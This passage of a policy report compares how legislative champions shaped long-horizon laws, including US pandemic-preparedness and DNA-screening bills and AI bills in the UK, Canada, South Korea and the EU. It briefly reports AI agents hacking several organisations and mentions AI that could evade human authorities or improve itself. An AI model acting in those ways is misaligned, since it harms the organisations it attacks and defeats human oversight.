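Congress would probably have passed some preparedness law without Burr as its sponsor. The 2001 anthrax letters, Hurricane Katrina and bird flu had drawn attention to the problem, the Bush administration had published a pandemic plan, and Kennedy was about to become the committee's chair. Burr had more influence on when the law passed and how BARDA was designed. A law passed a year or two later might still have been in place in time for Covid-19, but without BARDA the government would have been less able to pay for vaccines quickly.

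Congress has to renew much of PAHPA about every five years. When an authorisation expires, Congress can keep funding the programme, as it did here, but some legal powers end and agencies find it harder to plan. The renewals make it possible to compare Congress with and without Burr.

| Authorities expired | Renewal signed | Delay | Burr in the Senate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | March 2013 | 17 months | yes |
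| September 2018 | June 2019 | 9 months | yes |
| September 2023 | not by early December 2026 | more than 38 months | no, retired January 2023 |

The third gap is more than twice as long as the first, as one would expect if Burr had helped speed renewal. But Congress missed both earlier deadlines while he was in office, so the latest lapse by itself is not evidence that his retirement caused it. Three renewals are too few to separate the effect of losing one senator from the effects of everything else that changed after the pandemic.

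In July 2023, six months after Burr left, the Senate health committee approved a renewal by 17 votes to 3. Its sponsor was Bob Casey, the Pennsylvania Democrat who had worked with Burr on the 2019 version. The House committee in charge split along party lines. Democrats wanted the bill to include measures against drug shortages, and Republicans wanted to deal with those separately. The House still had its own champion for the bill in Eshoo, who remained the senior Democrat on the health subcommittee.

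The immediate cause in 2023 was therefore a dispute between the parties. That dispute does not explain the whole delay, because in December 2024 leaders of both parties agreed to include a renewal in a large year-end spending bill. Elon Musk and Donald Trump, then president-elect, attacked the bill, mostly over other provisions, and Republican leaders replaced it with a shorter one without the renewal.

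By then the legislators most likely to revive the bill were also leaving. Casey had lost his seat, and Eshoo retired in January 2025. Both had been among the main authors of the 2019 renewal, along with Burr. A senator with Burr's experience and standing among Republicans might have persuaded leaders to pass the agreed text in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers. The loss of these legislators is therefore a more plausible explanation for the delay after 2024 than for the original lapse.

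On 24 November 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another renewal bill. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) attributes uncertainty among health agencies, suppliers, and vaccine and drug makers to the lapse. The bill was introduced less than six weeks before the end of that Congress, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

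Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act on AI with Jay Obernolte. She founded a caucus on pandemic preparedness in 2020 and sits on the subcommittee that handles the renewal, where her party will hold the majority from January. She could become the bill's next champion, but she will have to divide her time between it and AI.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In June 2022 Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill requiring the government to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The dangers included nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and new technologies. Peters chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Portman was its senior Republican.

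The bill would have created a committee of officials from across the government. By December, Portman and Peters had added a revised version to the annual defence bill, which President Joe Biden signed on 23 December, less than two weeks before Portman retired. The final text gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency instead. It required them to report on the risks within a year and every ten years after that, and to add a plan for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the government's existing emergency plans.

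The provision could be attached to a larger bill because the leaders of the committee most likely to object had written and sponsored it. They also asked for a study and a plan, which cost little and imposed no duties on companies.

RAND, a research organisation, published the required assessment for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered six threats, including AI, and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The law does not require anyone to reduce those risks. Officials can use the assessment to support action, but they can also publish the next one on time without changing anything.

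Portman and Peters were harder to replace than Burr. Few members of Congress in 2022 talked about legislating on extinction, and no large industry or voting group was asking for the bill. Without Portman and Peters, Congress probably would not have passed such a law that year. But a sponsor may achieve more by improving an important law that would have passed anyway than by being essential to a modest one.

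Peters did not run again in 2026, so neither sponsor will be in the Senate when the next assessment is due. The ten-year cycle still gives the department a legal reason to repeat the assessment, but the department has no reminder as regular as the annual defence bill was for the Nunn–Lugar programme.

### Three years of gene-synthesis bills

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Most of the large ones check whether an ordered sequence comes from a dangerous virus or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, but US law did not require these checks. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that wants mandatory screening, cites tests in which several US companies shipped fragments of restricted viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

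In July 2023 Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) in the Senate, and Eshoo introduced it in the House. It would have directed the health secretary to regulate gene synthesis companies. The House bill's last recorded action was its referral to a subcommittee, three days after its introduction (ProPublica, *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*). Markey's bill went to the Senate health committee and stayed there, although his party held the Senate majority.

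Markey's bill had no cosponsors, according to The Lobby News' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*, an entry in an online bill tracker, and The Lobby News lists only two for Eshoo's, both Democrats. But Markey and Eshoo introduced a separate bill on AI and biological risk with Republicans Ted Budd and Dan Crenshaw, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills*.

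Budd also worked with Democrat John Hickenlooper on a milder screening bill. *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2023) criticizes the government for not updating its voluntary guidance to companies since 2010. Budd was evidently willing to work with Democrats on the subject, so Markey's bill probably lacked Republican support more because of its mandatory rules than because of Markey himself.

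Republican support for mandatory screening came later. On 29 January 2026, Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a new bill with Amy Klobuchar. Each ranked third in their party's Senate leadership, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists the bill's main parts as mandatory screening, a review of scattered federal rules, and a "sandbox" where companies can test new safeguards.

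The bill would give the commerce secretary a year to write the screening rules. Companies would also have to detect split orders, in which a customer buys parts of a pathogen from different suppliers to avoid notice. According to ARI, a company that broke the rules could face damages of up to $750,000, and anyone receiving federal money would have to stop buying from it. These terms are stricter than those in many Republican-sponsored bills, but the bill would also reduce duplication in federal oversight, which appeals to its supporters.

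Cotton and Klobuchar had more support than Markey and Eshoo. A national commission on biotechnology had recommended screening in 2025, and President Trump had asked for proposed legislation. The commission's newsletter (NSCEB, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds a rare combination of bipartisan concern about national security and industry support for binding rules, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

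Congress had still not passed a DNA screening mandate by mid-November. A House bill on the subject, H.R. 10197, appeared only on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, and it had not moved past committee. The late start left little time to agree on one text. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the security nonprofit NTI asked for a merged bill early in the next Congress, so supporters were evidently no longer counting on the current one.

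A less senior sponsor got further with a weaker bill. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, had one Republican cosponsor, Rich McCormick, according to the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Her bill asks a federal standards agency to help develop voluntary screening standards. The Congressional Record shows that the House passed it in July 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. Brian Babin, the science committee's Republican chairman, moved the bill himself. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* praises it for improving security "without new federal mandates".

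Cotton was one of the most senior Republicans in the Senate, while Salinas was in the minority and held no comparable leadership post. The difference in content is the most obvious explanation for her bill's progress, although the House also has an easier procedure for passing uncontroversial bills. A sponsor's seniority may help a bill less than content that the relevant committee chair is happy to advance.

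### The White House and the defence bill

On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, the White House issued its own screening policy. NTI explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Violators could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy replaces President Biden's 2024 policy and takes full effect in October 2027.

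Two presidents from different parties have imposed some screening, but Congress has passed no mandate. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president can change it, so it does not replace a law. It may also make a law harder to pass by giving members a reason to think the problem has been dealt with.

Other biotechnology measures became law as parts of larger bills. The BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal agencies' dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, failed to advance in the previous Congress, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* (2025). A revised version passed as part of the 2026 defence bill. This proposal, too, became less specific before enactment. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026) reports that the law does not name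 the Chinese companies listed in earlier versions.

A screening duty on every private DNA company would be harder to fit into a defence bill than these limits on federal contracts. In July the House passed the 2027 defence bill by only 219–206, and the Senate voted 50–46 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. This dispute, though unrelated to biosecurity, stalled the bill that usually carries biosecurity measures, at least for the summer.

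The idea of mandatory screening does not seem to have depended on either pair of sponsors. Markey and Eshoo put it before Congress early, but the commission and the president's order could have led to the Cotton–Klobuchar bill without them. If Cotton and Klobuchar had not sponsored it, another bipartisan pair might have, as members did in the House. As of late 2026, supporters lacked an agreed text and a decision by leaders to pass it.

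### What happens when a champion leaves

The Nunn–Lugar programme continued after both sponsors left Congress, while the PAHPA renewal is more than three years late. Burr may have been harder to replace, but the two laws were also renewed differently. The weapons programme was part of a bill that Congress passes every year, while PAHPA needed its own agreement every five years. In each PAHPA negotiation, members could try to add provisions they wanted, such as the rules on drug shortages.

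A champion still in office can reduce dependence on a single legislator, for example by choosing a permanent authority over one that expires or by training a successor. Burr had a good successor in Casey, but Casey lost reelection less than two years after Burr left. Sponsors from the same party and generation can leave office around the same time, so a group of younger members from both parties is safer than one successor.

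A law that never expires can also remain in place after it stops being useful, and opponents may refuse to vote for it. An expiry date often helps a sponsor pass a bill, but the next sponsor must then win a vote to renew it.

Burr's retirement is also a poor natural experiment, because he chose when to leave, and he left just as the Covid-19 emergency was ending and public health was becoming more partisan. A sudden death or an unexpected primary defeat would be better evidence, because the departure would be less related to the state of the issue. Researchers could compare the later progress of the departed member's bills with that of similar bills whose sponsors stayed.

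### The champions people remember

Nunn, Lugar and Burr are well known partly because their laws passed. Suppose that 100 members of Congress champion long-horizon issues and 10 succeed, and that later writers remember 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. An estimate based on the 18 remembered champions would put the success rate at 50%, five times the true rate of 10%.

Persistent members who fail are easy to find if one looks for them. Since 2016, Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war by Congress, and it has never become law. The bill challenges presidential power and divides the parties more than pandemic planning does, so its failure does not show that its sponsors lack skill. Leaving it out of the comparison would make persistence look more effective than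 it is.

Another error is to study only famous laws, which makes champions seem more necessary than they are. Nearly all of those laws had a champion, but such a study leaves out most of the routine provisions that pass inside large bills every year. NSCEB counted 26 enacted provisions based at least partly on its recommendations by August 2026, and few people outside the field could name the members of Congress behind them.

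A researcher could avoid both errors by studying the commission's recommendations, which all concern biotechnology and were published in April 2025, before anyone knew which would succeed. For each one, the researcher could record who took it up, how much work that member did in the first few months, which committee chair had to agree, and whether the text became law, either by itself or inside another bill. The sample would have to include recommendations that nobody sponsored, so that the sponsored ones could be compared with them.

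## AI and long-horizon bills in legislatures outside the United States

In Congress and the US states, members write their own bills and leaders decide which ones get a vote. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the prime minister and other ministers sit in the legislature, normally lead its majority, and introduce most of the bills that pass. A minister would usually sponsor a major AI law there. Other members can propose one, but to pass it they need the government's support or one of the few routes that ministers do not control.

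### Government time and private members' bills

A standing order of the House of Commons, the UK's elected chamber, gives government business priority on most days. Bills from members who are not ministers, known as private members' bills, usually get time only on Fridays. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, puts the normal allowance at 13 Fridays in a session, which typically lasts about a year. Only ministers may introduce a bill whose main aim is to create a tax or increase public spending, so other members would find it hard to set up a well-funded AI regulator.

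At the start of each session of the UK Parliament, a ballot picks 20 MPs at random to get first claim on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Opponents can still talk until the day's time runs out, and stopping them takes the votes of at least 100 MPs, which are hard to gather because many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, concludes that even limited opposition can defeat a popular bill.

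The table uses UK Parliament statistics on bills that came before the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, in 2015–16. The last row adds up 20 years of session totals from Hansard (1981), the official record of debates.

| Type of bill | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bills before the Lords, 2015–16 | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Private members' bills sent to the Lords by the Commons, 2015–16 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
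| Private members' bills that began in the Lords, 2015–16 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Private members' bills that began in the Commons, 1960–80 | 1,471 | 237 | 16% |

The six bills in the second row had already passed the Commons, so their perfect record mainly shows that the Commons is the harder chamber for such bills. A place in the ballot helps a bill become law. *The Success of Private Members' Bills* (House of Commons Information Office, 2010) lists 34 bills that became law in the three sessions from 1979 to 1982, 19 of them from the ballot. If each ballot had 20 places, as it does now, about a third of ballot bills became law.

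The government's 96% success rate overstates its power to turn a plan into law. Ministers seldom introduce a bill before their colleagues have agreed to it, so most abandoned plans are never counted. Government bills can also take a long time to pass. The Hansard Society found that only 22 of 51 had become law a year into the 2022–23 session.

Hachette Learning, an educational publisher, counts 357 UK Acts between the 2015 and 2024 elections, of which 255 began as government bills. Most of the other 102 were private members' bills, but not all of those were independent of the government. Departments often draft a bill and offer it to an MP who has won Friday debating time in the ballot, and the government then supports it with its votes.

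Backbenchers have still changed the law on subjects that governments preferred to avoid. PoliticsHome describes how Leo Abse, a Labour MP, sponsored the bill that partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967. Abse took over the bill after its previous sponsor, Humphry Berkeley, lost his seat, so the cause survived the loss of one member. The bill still depended on the government, which was officially neutral but gave it extra time. In 2019 MPs twice voted to take over days reserved for government business and pass bills against leaving the European Union without a deal, which they could do because the government had no reliable majority.

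### Lord Holmes's bill and the government's promise

Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the Lords, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. The bill covers AI in general, not just AI safety.

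The dates of the bill's stages come from Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, an online bill tracker, and most of the government's statements come from Hansard (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Holmes introduces his bill under a Conservative government |
| May 2024 | The bill reaches its last stage in the Lords, then dies when Parliament dissolves for an election |
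| July 2024 | The new Labour government promises binding rules for developers of the most powerful models |
| March 2025 | Holmes reintroduces his bill |
| May 2026 | A new session begins without a government AI bill, and Holmes's second bill has lapsed |
| June 2026 | Holmes opens a Lords debate on the case for an AI bill |

Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the second bill had the same text as the first. It made less progress, with no recorded activity after the day Holmes introduced it. Holmes was still calling for a cross-sector law in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), and in June and July he pressed ministers in the Lords to write one.

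The UK's 2024 election is a useful test of party control because it replaced a government that preferred to rely on existing regulators with one whose manifesto promised binding rules, and gave the new government a large Commons majority. More than two years later, there was still no bill. Party control helped predict who would promise binding rules, but not whether those rules would become law.

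Ministers never fully explained the change. In the June debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had dropped its commitment. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AI has many uses and that each sector's regulator understands its own risks. Both points were already true when Labour made the commitment. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, objected that a powerful model can be dangerous before anyone uses it in a particular sector.

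The peers who wanted a law disagreed about what it should do. Lord Thomas preferred a single regulator, while Harper wanted a short law that left the work to existing regulators. Lord Tarassenko wanted to give legal independence to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Ministers had set up the institute without an Act and could close it the same way. Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill on this, but it was not drawn in the Lords ballot, which assigns early places at random.

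### Members of the governing party

Alex Sobel had advantages that Holmes lacked, as a Labour MP and chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In September 2026, the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for an AI bill and a single regulator. That month Sobel also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

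More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the debate on its principle, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted little progress without the government's backing. Sobel also has less power than a US committee chair, because his committee investigates and reports but does not decide which bills advance.

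The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement, because copyright owners can sue a developer but training on their work is unlikely to be a crime. On 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers.

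Members had a better chance of changing the law by amending a bill the government already wanted to pass. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried to add a power to halt runaway AI systems to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Ministers rejected the idea. In October they announced their own amendments on loss of control, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Clement-Jones may have influenced the amendments, but AI agents had hacked several organisations that summer, which gave ministers a reason to act anyway.

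An amendment to a UK bill has to fit the bill's subject, so this route is narrower than amending the US defence bill. For example, an amendment on incident reporting would fit a cyber bill more easily than one that created a licensing system for AI developers.

On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, a proposed international agreement and the cyber bill, but no bill on frontier developers. Burnham had made the issue a higher priority without choosing to legislate on it. His party already had the votes, so a decision by him or a senior minister would probably improve a frontier bill's chances more than several additional Labour MPs would.

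### Future generations in Wales and Westminster

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which the Welsh government introduced, requires Welsh public bodies to set objectives that take account of people not yet born. It also created a commissioner to advise those bodies and review their work. In 2020 John Bird, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party, introduced a similar bill for the whole UK. Peers debated versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but it did not become law.

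Jane Davidson, the Welsh minister responsible for sustainability from 2007 to 2011, championed what became the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. She wanted a stronger law because she thought the existing duty on the government had changed too little. Labour put the idea in its 2011 manifesto, and she left the Welsh Assembly that year. Later ministers consulted on it and wrote the bill, and Carl Sargeant took it through its final stages. Labour held half of the 60 seats, so he could not count on passing the bill without support or abstentions from other parties.

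Because the government backed the Welsh bill, it had drafters, legislative time and most of the votes it needed. Ministers still had to keep the proposal going as posts changed hands several times, and make it acceptable to the Assembly. The manifesto commitment made that easier, although Labour's later manifesto promise on AI shows that such commitments do not force ministers to act. Bird could publicise his bill and improve its text, but he could not give it time in the Commons.

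The Welsh bill and Bird's bill are an imperfect comparison. Bird's would have imposed duties on the UK government, and the Conservatives were in power when he introduced it. But Labour also left the idea out of its first legislative programme at Westminster after taking power in 2024. The Welsh government may have found it easier to accept duties that mainly concern planning and reporting in a small country.

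### Canada's government bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows that a minister's sponsorship is not always enough for a bill to become law. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, introduced it in June 2022 as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little and that the proposed AI commissioner would answer to the minister who promoted the industry.

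The Liberal government lacked a majority and relied on votes from the New Democratic Party. The House of Commons sent the bill to committee in April 2023. Champagne proposed substantial amendments that autumn, including duties for general-purpose AI systems, but the committee never finished its work. In late 2024 a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and the parliamentary session ended at his request, which ended every unfinished bill.

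The failure of a government bill was less unusual in Canada than it would have been in the UK. *Unfinished Business*, an article in the *Canadian Parliamentary Review*, found that only half of the 40 government bills introduced in the 2020–21 session became law, about the normal rate for recent minority parliaments. A minority government that controls the timetable can still lack the votes to finish a committee stage or end a dispute.

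Champagne's choices probably mattered too. Combining the AI rules with privacy law put them in a bill the government considered important, but tied them to arguments about privacy. A separate AI bill with a clear definition might have moved faster, or might never have got parliamentary time. After the Liberals won the April 2025 election, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, put more emphasis on helping businesses adopt AI and did not simply bring back the old act. The governing party was the same, but the minister, the prime minister and relations with the United States had changed, so it is unclear how much of the shift was due to Solomon.

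### Choosing sponsors by lottery

Since 2004, Canada's House of Commons has used a lottery to decide the order in which members outside the government can have a bill or motion debated. Such random assignment is rare in research on legislators. The parliament often ends before members drawn late get their turn.

*A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success* (Loewen, Koop and colleagues, 2014) uses the lottery that sets the order in which members can propose legislation to test whether proposing it wins votes. Simply comparing members who propose more with those who propose less would not settle this, because skilled politicians probably propose more and also campaign better. The lottery removes this problem, much as very close elections do, because only luck separates members with early places from those with late ones.

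The outcome was each member's vote share at the next election. In the first two parliaments with the lottery, governing-party members with early places gained an average of 2.73 percentage points over colleagues without them. *The effects of proposal power on incumbents' vote share* (Green and Sevi, 2022) added four more parliaments, for 1,266 cases in all. Of the 599 members who won a chance to propose and ran again, 573 made a proposal. None of the 667 with losing numbers did.

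The gain disappeared in the larger dataset. The estimate was 0.6 points across all members, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.6, and about 0.06 points for members of the governing party. Voters therefore gave members little or no reward for proposing legislation, which weakens one motive for championing a bill in a country where people vote mainly for parties.

Neither study measured how the lottery affected enactment. Green and Sevi report that the House adopted 63% of proposals from governing-party members and 23% from the opposition. The lottery did not assign members to parties, so this gap may reflect differences in what the two groups proposed. For example, governing-party members may have avoided ideas their ministers disliked. A third of the proposals were motions, which don't become law, and a bill adopted by the House must still go through further stages.

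The lottery also randomizes who gets debating time, not how skilled members are or how much priority they give an issue. Some winners care deeply about an issue, and others accept a safe proposal from their party. Members who lose the lottery have no proposal that could pass, so comparing winners' bills with losers' bills would only confirm that a bill needs debating time.

A better test would record, before the draw, which members had already worked hard on a particular issue. Researchers could then compare the issues of members who drew early places with those of members who drew late ones, to see how often Parliament later passed a law on them by any route, including a government bill. This would count cases where a member with a late place persuaded a minister or a colleague to act. Few members specialise in AI safety, so the study would have to cover many issues and several parliaments.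 The UK's ballots would allow a similar comparison.

### South Korea's merged bill

South Korea's National Assembly, controlled by the opposition Democratic Party, passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The parties agreed on the bill even though they were in bitter conflict. Twelve days earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law.

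The act's content made it easier for legislators to agree. Much of it promotes the AI industry by supporting data centres, research and training. The act also requires companies to label some AI-generated content and to manage the risks of models trained above a computing threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with penalties of $1 million or more in the US frontier laws. A law that imposed higher costs on companies might not have won 260 votes.

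South Korean legislators can introduce bills themselves, and the AI Basic Act combined 19 bills from members of both main parties. With so many similar bills, losing any one sponsor would probably have made little difference. The science and technology committee did the harder work of merging them. The Assembly's records list bills merged this way as discarded, so a simple count of sponsors' successes would show 19 failures and one committee bill that passed.

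A subcommittee had approved an earlier merged bill in February 2023, but civil society groups objected to its principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. That bill expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The later bill dropped the principle. By then, ChatGPT's spread and the European Union's new law had made AI regulation more urgent for both parties.

### Rapporteurs and the EU AI Act

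In the European Union, only the Commission, its executive, can formally propose most laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can rewrite a proposal but must agree on the final text. No party or government controls the Parliament's agenda the way ministers control the agenda of the UK House of Commons. For each law, the Parliament appoints one or more members called rapporteurs, who draft its position and lead its negotiations.

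The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, became joint rapporteurs and published their first draft in April 2022. The draft carries their names and predates other members' amendments, so some changes to the proposal are easier to trace to individuals than in most laws.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Benifei and Tudorache's draft, 2022 | Final law, 2024 |
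|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Allowed as a high-risk use, with safeguards | Banned | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Public register of high-risk AI | Companies register their systems | Public authorities also register their use of them | Kept, but police and migration entries are not public |

Both changes survived in a weaker form after national governments objected. Civil rights groups had also campaigned for similar limits. Another social democrat or liberal might have written much the same draft, but a conservative might not have. The political groups' choice of who led on the law therefore mattered, as did the two rapporteurs themselves.

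It is less clear who wrote the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the act closest to an AI safety bill. The Commission's proposal included no specific duties for these models. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wrote the first text on them. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Benifei and Tudorache drafted stricter duties, and the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

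That November France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. In December Parliament and the Council, for which the Spanish minister Carme Artigas negotiated, agreed to keep binding duties for all general-purpose models and add stricter ones for those that pose systemic risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. The rapporteurs' refusal to give up binding rules probably helped, but a large majority in Parliament had voted for their position, and the Commission also wanted rules.

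A rapporteur has more control over a law's content than most private members in the UK, but cannot start the legislative process. Without the Commission's proposal, Benifei and Tudorache could only have asked for one. Political groups bid for the rapporteur role on important laws and give it to members they trust. Tudorache had already chaired the Parliament's special committee on AI, which helped him get the role.
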